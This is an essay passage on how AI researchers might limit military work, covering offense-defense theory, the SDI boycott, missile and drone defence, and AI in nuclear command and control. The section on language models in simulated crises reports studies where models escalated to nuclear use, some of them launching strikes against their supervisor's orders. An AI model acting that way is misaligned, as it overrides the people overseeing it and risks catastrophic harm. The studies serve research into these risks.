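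Limiting researchers to defensive work requires telling defensive weapons from offensive ones, and people doubted that this was possible long before Jervis wrote. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga joked that a weapon's character depended on which end of it you were looking at. The French foreign minister thought it could be judged only by the intentions of the country concerned. Germany claimed in 1932 that French border forts were offensive, because an army can shelter in them before it attacks. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that a blurred boundary still has clear cases on either side. Jervis largely agreed with Simon. He accepted that the character of many weapons depends on the situation, but thought that forts, fixed guns and warning systems were almost purely defensive.

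Scholars also disagree about how to define and measure the balance between offence and defence. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) answered critics who said it could not be measured. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists many meanings of the phrase in cybersecurity, including relative spending, extent of damage and inconvenience. Because there are so many, it recommends asking how to shift the balance towards defence rather than which side it favours now.

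Even that advice may be too simple. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they arm heavily and still fight large wars. When offence has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and shorter. If the model is right, a researcher who helps defenders a little in a world that strongly favours attackers could make things worse. This is only one model, though, and I doubt many people would turn down work on bomb shelters because of it.

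### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that most theorists treated the offense-defense balance as fixed for a given era of technology, and asked how it changes when both sides invest more. They use a function, F(A, D), for the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D, and work it out for several kinds of attack.

In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his troops evenly. The attacker concentrates his troops at a few points, but can't usefully put more than one unit at any of them, and he needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has one unit of troops, the defender has only 0.1 at each point, so the attacker loses 0.2 getting through and 0.8 survives. If each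 side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at each point and none of the attacker's troops get through.

They treat the search for zero-days, software flaws that the makers and users don't know about, in much the same way. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have found A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender missed. When a program has ten flaws and each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5 such flaws on average.

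For missiles fired at a warship, they use the formula Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). P is the chance that an interceptor hits the missile it is aimed at, and Q is the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship. The table gives results from all three formulas when both sides invest equally. The missile column uses invented values of 80% for P and 100% for Q.

| Investment by each side | Invading troops who break through | Flaws that only the attacker knows | Missiles that hit the ship |
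|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The columns use different units, so only their shapes can be compared. In invasions and the search for software flaws, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, because the defender eventually covers every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably never reaches that later stage, because the interceptors needed would be so numerous that they got in each other's way.

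The paper's models are very simple, but it finds the same pattern after relaxing many of their assumptions about invasions and flaws. It predicts that the pattern will matter more as AI and robotics let both sides scale up cheaply. If a researcher's work reaches attackers as well as defenders, whether it helps protect anyone depends on where the two sides are on the curve, which she will rarely know.

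### Missile defence and the Star Wars pledge

A shield against nuclear missiles can make a first strike more attractive, even though the shield itself can't hurt anybody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states have 1,000 warheads each and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If the other state attacks first with all 1,000, 900 get through and the shield makes little difference. But if the state with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, its enemy has only 100 left to retaliate with, and the shield can stop them all.

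The shield is therefore far more useful to a state that strikes first. Because the other state can work this out, it has a reason to launch early in a crisis, before it loses its warheads, and to build more warheads in peacetime.

The result changes if the same interceptors protect missile silos instead of cities. An enemy then gains less by striking first, because more of the owner's missiles survive to retaliate. The owner's cities are as exposed as before, so the owner has no new reason to attack. The same research on tracking warheads could therefore make war more or less likely, depending on what the shield protects.

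In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (*They Called It Star Wars*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which its critics called Star Wars. In June 1985 two Cornell physicists, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, began circulating a petition against it. The faculty version, which the American Physical Society reproduces in shortened form, calls SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". Its signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

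By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* puts the share at 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments. Kogut, one of the organisers, later counted nearly 7,000 signers and 21 Nobel laureates in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*.

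The signers rejected the argument that SDI was harmless because it was defensive. Kogut's main reason for the boycott was that space weapons "would both threaten and invite a first strike". The signers also argued in their pledge that taking the money would lend a university's name to a dubious programme when its backers wanted prestige to win over Congress. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that applying for funds implied an endorsement that no disclaimer could cancel.

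The pledge's effect is hard to judge. James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, said it would have no impact "whatsoever", because most signers worked in fields the programme didn't need. His office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in early 1986 and could fund only 10% of them, so it could have lost most of its applicants and still spent its money, though perhaps on weaker work.

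But the signers had said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress, and for fiscal 1987 Congress approved $3.5 billion of the $5.35 billion the President had requested, according to Physics Today. The general in charge of SDI had testified that even a $1 billion cut would have a "major, major impact". Congress had other reasons to be sceptical, including cost and arms control, so the whole shortfall can't be attributed to the pledge. The cuts also didn't end the programme, which had received $20.2 billion over seven years when Time reported a further cut by the House.

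As a rule for individuals, the pledge was unusually clear. A physicist knew whether she had applied to the SDI office and didn't have to decide whether a particular laser was defensive. But the same simple rule also excluded work that many physicists supported. In a telephone poll of 549 of them, 77% favoured basic laboratory research on SDI and 62% opposed deploying it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, commissioned the poll, but a polling firm picked the physicists at random.

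The pledge also suited professors better than employees. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories often can't choose who pays for their work, and for some of them signing would have amounted to resigning. They instead circulated a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Many safety researchers at AI companies are in a similar position today.

Some people who disliked SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed "deep concern" about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution in restraining university research". Computer scientists also found it harder than physicists to agree. *Speaking as scientists* attributes this to their subjects, because physicists could appeal to natural laws while computer scientists argued about complex systems and how organisations build them. AI safety researchers mostly make arguments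 like the computer scientists', so they may also struggle to agree.

### The missile question put to Anthropic

A Pentagon official reportedly used missile defence to argue against Anthropic's rules, which barred the military from using its models with autonomous weapons. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them.

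People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every contract draft the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence "and similar uses".

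The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), published three days later, differs on the details, placing the meeting in January and describing the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official paraphrased Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out", which Anthropic again denied. No transcript has settled the matter, and both sides had a contract at stake. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligning Anthropic* points out that all such accounts in the dispute are claims without proof.

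Whatever Amodei said, two reasonable limits conflict in the hypothetical. Missile defence is about the easiest case for a researcher who will work on defence but not offence, though it is a hard one for a researcher who refuses to work on autonomous weapons, because an interceptor may have to act within seconds, before a person could approve the target.

An exception for missile defence resolves that conflict, but Strange Loop Canon objects that anyone could think of a dozen more scenarios and request an exception for each. A Pentagon official likewise told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". The phrase "similar uses" is also a problem. It would presumably cover shooting down cruise missiles and drones, but it might also cover bombing a launcher before it fires, which some officers would call missile defence even though the people near the launcher would call it an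 attack.

An exception that described the equipment would be less open to dispute. For example, it could allow a model to direct interceptors that can engage only objects already in flight towards a protected area. That wording would allow both versions of Michael's scenario but not the strike on the launcher.

### Shooting down drones

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI described the work as protecting US personnel and said it did not involve building systems designed to harm others. This description is close to the design sense of "defensive", which suits counter-drone systems because a drone can be destroyed without killing anyone.

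Even so, the same tracking software may fall on either side of the limit. A system that follows a drone can often work out where it took off, and so roughly where its pilot is. If the software sends the drone's path to a gun that shoots it down, the work is defensive by almost anyone's standard. If it also sends the pilot's position to an artillery unit, it is finding targets. A researcher therefore needs to know where the software's output goes.

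More counter-drone work may not make anyone safer at first. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing drone swarms to help attackers initially. They think it "plausible but far from certain" that defenders will catch up later. This could happen if defenders use swarms of their own and not mainly guns, since defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

OpenAI's restriction applied to one project, and the company did not base its later Pentagon terms on it. None of the exclusions in those terms separates defence from attack, so a researcher who was comfortable with the 2024 project because it was defensive could not rely on them for the same assurance.

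### Finding flaws in software

In cybersecurity, the same discovery helps both defenders and attackers. Suppose a researcher uses a model to read a mail program's code, and it finds that the program copies each message into memory without checking the message's length. She can fix this with a line or two of code, but an attacker can exploit it by writing an overlong message that spills into neighbouring memory and takes over the machine. Even the fix can help the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack everyone who hasn't updated.

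Controlling who has the tool is therefore the sensible approach, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side can find two. The attacker then has 1.6 zero-days on average. If a new AI model doubles what both sides can find, the attacker has 2.4. If only the defender gets the model, the attacker has 1.2, half as many as when both sides have it.

AI companies have begun to restrict access in roughly this way. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of OpenAI's newest model (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). In June 2026, Michael, the US official in the missile dispute, called models such as Anthropic's Mythos "cyber weapons" and said that companies had a responsibility to be careful with them (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard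 models against exploitation*). That week the White House ordered the creation of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with a role for industry.

Vetting can establish who a customer is, but it doesn't control what the customer does with the flaws it finds. A bank's security team will almost certainly fix them. A military cyber unit may fix some and keep others for breaking into an enemy's networks, since both are part of its job. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthropic has said the Pentagon used Claude in cyberwarfare, though the company didn't say whether that meant attack or defence. A researcher who counts every approved customer as a defender is relying on the customer's defensive stance, which may change.

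Vetting also does little for people who never use the tool. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable result for defenders assumes that organisations invest in defence. Leading technology companies generally do. But if a small hospital finds none of the ten flaws in its software, an attacker can use every flaw he discovers. A model used by large, well-funded defenders helps the hospital only if they find flaws in software that it also uses and the hospital installs the fixes.

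If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this helps the defender. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is less optimistic. It compares the insecurity added by an extra unit of attacking AI with the insecurity removed by an extra unit of defending AI, and finds that this ratio can shift towards the attacker as the defender invests more. Part of the attacker's gain in this model grows with the defender's own AI, presumably because there is more of it to subvert. The ratio describes one moment in a race and doesn't predict the winner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the matter open, warning that defensive AI may speed up offence in ways that are hard to predict.

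### A rule that a researcher could use

Posture matters most for the risk of war, as the SDI protesters saw, but researchers are badly placed to judge it, and a new government can change it without changing the weapons. Researchers usually can't see the operation at all, but before they start work they can find out a good deal about a system's design, including where its output goes.

A researcher could agree to work only on systems that can't do harm until something attacks what they protect, and that don't pass targets to anything else. An anti-drone gun meets this rule, but a tracker that reports the drone pilot's position to artillery doesn't. The rule would keep her from building the systems that carry out an attack, but her work could still help one. For example, it would have allowed work on Egypt's air defences in 1973, which protected the troops attacking across the Suez Canal.

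National missile shields need an exception because they pass the design test but can still make a first strike more tempting. The SDI pledge is a better model for them. A researcher can refuse to work on a named programme because it would weaken another nuclear state's ability to retaliate, without claiming that interceptors are offensive weapons.

For work on software flaws, she could require anyone who uses her tool to report every flaw promptly to the people who maintain the software. A bank would probably accept that condition, but a military that wants to keep some flaws for its own attacks would have to refuse or ask for an exemption. She would then learn what the work was for before starting it.

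## What would it take to keep AI work out of nuclear command and control?

The satellites and radars that would cue a national missile shield would also warn a president of incoming missiles, which makes them part of nuclear command and control (NC3). NC3 is where governments, campaigners and AI researchers come closest to agreeing on a limit. Most nuclear states already say they do nearly everything needed to stop AI from ordering a launch. Keeping AI out of everything that leads up to the order would be far harder, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a state had done it. Most of the danger seems to lie in those earlier steps, so a researcher who wants to avoid contributing to it needs a wider limit than the one presidents have endorsed.

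### From warning to release

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, describe nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as connected systems for purposes including situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and carrying out commands. For a leader who may have to order a strike, NC3 serves six main functions.

| Function | What happens | Where AI might come in |
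|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch | Telling a rocket's heat from sunlight on cloud |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the signs mean an attack, by whom and how large | Combining several sensors into one estimate |
| Planning | Staff prepare strike options and keep them up to date | Drafting and comparing options |
| Decision | The leader chooses whether to use nuclear weapons | Recommending an option, or choosing one |
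| Communication | Networks carry warnings up to the leader and orders down to the crews | Routing messages around damaged links |
| Release | Crews confirm that an order is genuine and launch | Checking the order and starting the launch |

In practically every nuclear state, the authority to order a strike appears to rest with the head of state alone, according to Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*. That person depends on the other command and control functions for nearly everything he or she knows about an attack, and may have very little time to decide. Arms Control Today (2018) describes a president facing a short deadline "fraught with confusion and emotion".

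Computers have done some of the work of nuclear command and control for decades. In this setting, Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" only for systems trained on large datasets, not for systems that follow pre-programmed rules. The difference matters for testing because testers can read a rule but mostly have to infer what a trained system will do from its past behavior.

### The narrow limit and the wide one

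Under the narrow limit, no AI system may decide to launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The clearest supporters of the wide limit, which keeps AI out of all six functions, are disarmament campaigners. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, which follows the UN's disarmament committee, predicts "catastrophic" results if hallucinations (confident errors by a model), opaque reasoning and machine speed enter a system it already considers precarious. It also approvingly quotes Cameroon's statement that "No algorithm should ever decide the fate of humanity." Taken literally, that statement supports only the narrow limit.

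Several positions fall in between. Britain and France promise "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and assessment, but it doesn't exclude AI from anything, because a person can control an action that AI also performs. Simmons-Elder and colleagues, who called NC3 the clearest red line, would still accept tightly constrained AI for strategic advice. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation that includes a former State Department arms control expert, calls the narrow limit "only the starting point".

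One argument against the wide limit is that it would also rule out improvements. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes possible gains in planning and in predictive maintenance (forecasting when a part will fail). It recommends that states restrict themselves and put avoiding catastrophe first. I find the case for predictive maintenance easy to accept, at least as long as nobody uses the forecasts to tell a president how many missiles will work.

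The narrow limit's weakness is that a leader can follow it and still launch by mistake. If a president orders a strike because an AI system misidentified a cloud as a missile, the limit has still been met, because a human made the decision.

### How far to trust an alarm

Nuclear attacks are far rarer than the drone software's targets, so most alarms from even a very accurate warning system will be false. In an invented example, a system reports every hour on whether missiles are coming, and an attack happens in one hour in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without an attack. Over a million hours, or about 114 years, it will on average detect 0.99 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore 0.99 / (0.99 + 100), or about 1%.

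Raising the detection rate to 100% would leave the chance that an alarm signals a real attack at about 1%, while cutting false alarms to one in every million hours without an attack would raise it to about 50%.

A second sensor helps even more if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a radar is exactly as good as the satellite and their errors are unrelated. Both will give a false alarm in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, so when both report an attack, it is real about 99% of the time. Now suppose that one AI model interprets both sensors, and that in one of every 100 false alarms from the satellite, it misreads the radar in the same way. Joint false alarms become 100 times as common, and a joint alarm is real only about half the time. Testing each sensor separately would miss this change, because each would look as accurate as before.

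Better assurance could therefore do a lot of good. A safety researcher who looked for shared errors might find this one, but the wide limit, if applied strictly, would forbid her to look. Her evidence would also be hard to gather. To be 95% confident that false alarms come in fewer than one quiet hour in a million, she would need about three million quiet hours without a false alarm, which is more than 340 years. She could simulate those hours, but Mennesson and Harjani point out that developers have little training data and few benchmarks for such systems, and that a system that does well in simulation may struggle in real operations. An enemy might also have corrupted the training data so that the system ignores certain threats.

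Officers can catch false alarms themselves if they have time. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger.

Giving officers less time to check alarms can undo the gains from better warning software. Suppose officers with enough time recognise 99% of false alarms and never dismiss a real attack. New software cuts false alarms to a tenth, but it also delivers its assessment sooner, so planners shorten the time for checking, and officers now recognise only half of the false alarms. They therefore mistake five times as many false alarms for attacks as before.

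| | False alarms per million hours | Left after officers check | Chance that a remaining alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, full check | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| New software, full check | 10 | 0.1 | 91% |
| New software, hurried check | 10 | 5 | 17% |

If the officers hurry their check, the president is worse informed than before the software was improved. Planners could give the officers the minutes that the software saves, but they may not feel free to if a rival is shortening its own response time.

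People under pressure may also check less than they could. Mennesson and Harjani warn that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's, so operators may rely on it too much. According to the Stanley Center, the radar and fire-control system on the USS Vincennes, an American warship, identified an Iranian passenger jet as a fighter in 1988. The ship shot the jet down, even though it had a crew to catch such an error.

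### Language models in the leader's chair

For planning and advice, the worry is more about what a language model would recommend than about false alarms. Researchers have studied this mostly by putting models in charge of states in simulated crises.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two early studies. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for imaginary nations, with options from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear ones were rare. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning didn't prevent this.

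Payne (2026) built a longer game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

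Claude went at least as far as using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

These percentages are based on 14 appearances per model, so Gemini's 7% for strategic war is a single game. Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

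A much simpler experiment shows how fragile such results are. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for the last move in a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win and that nobody could retaliate, and didn't mention civilians. The decision was presented as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

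When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%. When the prompt stayed in English but the instruction asked for reasoning in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Testing Claude in only one language, with one wording, would therefore have given a misleading rate. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

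Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tried to measure this instability directly. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios as multiple-choice questions, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times with the answer options in random order, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM), and under 2% chose actual use. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

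GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, with wildly different results.

| Study | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear state through a crisis lasting many turns | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an opponent without nuclear weapons | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |
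| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options in a written scenario | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The three measures count different things, and none of them is the single rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear use. The games also leave out things a real adviser would do. Jensen and colleagues note that their options omit private signals, consulting allies and asking for more information, and that they have no human answers for comparison. As with Drinkall's simulations, newer models exist and military versions may behave differently.

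The studies support a modest conclusion about planning. A staff officer who asks a model for a recommendation sees one answer, but on about a quarter of such questions, a second try might have switched the recommendation from non-nuclear to nuclear or the reverse. Testing for consistency wouldn't be enough to make the model safe, because Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of them.

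### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point, and that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. The statement covers one of the six functions and gives neither side a way to check on the other.

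American law adds a little protection. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Congress can question officials about this policy and withhold money, but the statement sets no penalty. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the military adopts AI, and neither had passed by late November, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, wants Congress to build on a separate proposal by Elissa Slotkin and write human-in-the-loop requirements into law.

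The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution of 1 December 2025. In it, states demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. They also urged nuclear states to publish policies saying that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution covers all of nuclear command and control, but it doesn't ask anyone to keep AI out.

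The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani report that France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits, while Russia wanted nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. Several of these governments had already promised human control in their own statements. Mennesson and Harjani think these governments wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

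The United States was hostile to UN action on military AI more generally. Its delegation said a companion resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That resolution passed by 167 to 5, according to the United Nations.

The newest commitment is the vaguest. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve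 humans, Bessent says*.

These phrases set different limits. The first covers any military decision and the others only major ones, and Bessent didn't define "major". A nuclear launch is surely major, but a change in alert levels or the jamming of a warning satellite might not be. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed, since a person who switches a system on is involved in what it does next. The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is similarly open to interpretation.

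All of this rests on one official's television interview. Frudd writes that the White House did not answer the Epoch Times's request for comment. The written declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had issued the day before covers other subjects, which Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes as UN reform, fuel, international courts and the old vow that nuclear war must never happen. The declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Bessent has separately worked with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, on a dialogue in which each country can notify the other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That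 dialogue could one day include questions about nuclear systems.

| Commitment | What it covers | What it binds | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody in law | Whether both governments repeat it in their doctrine |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | US policy, without a penalty | What officials tell Congress |
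| UN resolution, 2025 | All of NC3 | Nobody in law | Whether nuclear states publish the policies |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent describes it | "Major" military actions | Unclear | Very little without an agreed text |

Inspecting the systems themselves would be much harder than reading policies. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can yet make a comparable measurement of software, and a state could replace a program the day after an inspection. The narrow limit is easier to demonstrate than the wide one. For example, a host could, without opening any computer, show visitors that a launch takes two people with keys, but the visitors would not learn how the warning reached the people who gave the order.

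States may also not always want to reassure each other. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system can be more credible, because people have less power to back down. A government that accepted this finding would have a reason to abandon even the narrow limit.

### Office software, code and summaries

A further problem with the wide limit is that AI can affect nuclear decisions without being installed in an NC3 system. A model that schedules a headquarters' meetings is harmless enough, but one that summarises intelligence on missile forces can mislead officers by leaving things out, as it could in targeting. If it omits an adversary's announcement of an exercise, officers may mistake ordinary movements for preparations to attack and be more likely to believe a false alarm. Jensen and colleagues refer to this kind of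 influence when they say that models may shape the assessments that reach decision-makers even where people still make the decision.

Code assistants are harder still to exclude. Suppose a contractor's programmer uses one to update the software that passes satellite warnings to a command centre, and the suggested code mishandles duplicate messages, so that one launch appears as ten. The finished program follows fixed rules, so by Mennesson and Harjani's definition it contains no AI, yet the error came from a model and can have the same effect as a bad classifier. A ban on AI in NC3 would not prevent this error, but ordinary code review and testing might catch it.

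The Pentagon is also making NC3 less separate from conventional command systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe its plan for joint command and control, which uses AI to "make sense" of incoming information for commanders and is meant to integrate nuclear command, among other things. If the nuclear and conventional systems share data, a researcher who improves the conventional one may also be improving what nuclear officers see.

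For these reasons I doubt that anyone who works on a general-purpose model can honestly promise that her work stays out of nuclear command and control. She can instead promise to refuse any task whose known purpose is warning, assessment, nuclear planning, recommending a launch, carrying orders or releasing weapons, and to refuse to adapt a model for staff who do those jobs. She could then work on the meeting scheduler but not the missile summary. She would still have no control over the contractor's programmer, and she should say so.

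A government could go further, because it can see the whole chain. The two-sensor calculation suggests that, whatever AI does in warning, at least one route from sensor to president should work without AI, and the officers on that route should have time to disagree. This rule is less strict than the wide limit, but it would protect against shared errors, which a promise that a human will decide does not.

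### Nuclear work outside the chain

Researchers can work with a nuclear agency without working on nuclear command. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's warheads and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the agency had developed a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

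The agency knows which questions suggest that somebody is trying to build a bomb, and much of that knowledge is secret. The company can see what people ask its model, which the agency cannot.

Most of the classifier's flags will probably be false too, because very few people who ask about nuclear technology are building a weapon. But a false flag means that a student gets an unhelpful answer or a reviewer spends a few minutes checking it, and nobody has to act on it before a missile lands. That makes an imperfect detector much easier to justify here than in missile warning.

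A researcher could work on this classifier and still refuse every job in the six functions, because its output never reaches a warning centre or a president. A rule against any work with nuclear weapons agencies would stop her from doing so, and the work would then go to people with fewer scruples or less skill, or perhaps not get done. It is reasonable to worry that, like the embedded tester, she will be drawn into the next job. If that job is an early-warning model, she will need to have decided beforehand to refuse it.

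## Can a researcher advise a military, or do basic research for it, without developing weapons?

A researcher who fears that one military job will lead to another may prefer to avoid weapons work. She could give advice but build nothing, or do research too basic for anyone to make a weapon from it yet. The advice limit works if she only tells officials what AI systems can't do, but she begins to develop a weapon once she helps write its requirements, well before she writes any code. The basic-research limit is weaker because the Pentagon's budget categories show roughly how far a project is from a finished product, but are a poor guide to what the product will be used for.

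### Four things people call advice

Suppose a contractor is building an armed patrol boat that steers itself around a harbour. Its software estimates the probability that each approaching vessel is hostile. If the estimate is above 95%, the boat may fire on its own. Otherwise, a person ashore decides whether to fire.

A safety researcher could advise on this boat in four ways. She could tell an admiral what such software can't do, for example that it tends to be overconfident about vessels unlike those in its training data, so he shouldn't rely on it to refer a decision to a person when it should. She could help write the requirements, including one that about 95% of the vessels the software rates as 95% likely to be hostile must be hostile. She could review the contractor's design by running the software on recorded approaches and comparing its percentages with what the vessels turned out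 to be. Or she could solve any problem she finds in the review.

The review might show that only 88% of the vessels the software scores at 98% are hostile. The software computes each percentage from a raw score, s, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a raw score of 4 becomes 98%. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy, divides every raw score by the same number before applying the formula. Dividing by 2 turns the raw score of 4 into 2 and the percentage into 88%, which matches the recordings. The boat used to fire on its own at any raw score above about 2.9, and now it needs a score above about 5.9.

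Adding that division is plainly development, even though it takes one line of code and makes the boat request help more often. The researcher may already have supplied it in her review, because any competent engineer who reads that 98% should have been 88% can work out the division.

| Role | What she provides | What she leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Telling officials what a system can't do | A general warning | Whether to build the boat at all, and how |
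| Writing requirements | A standard that the boat must meet | How to meet it |
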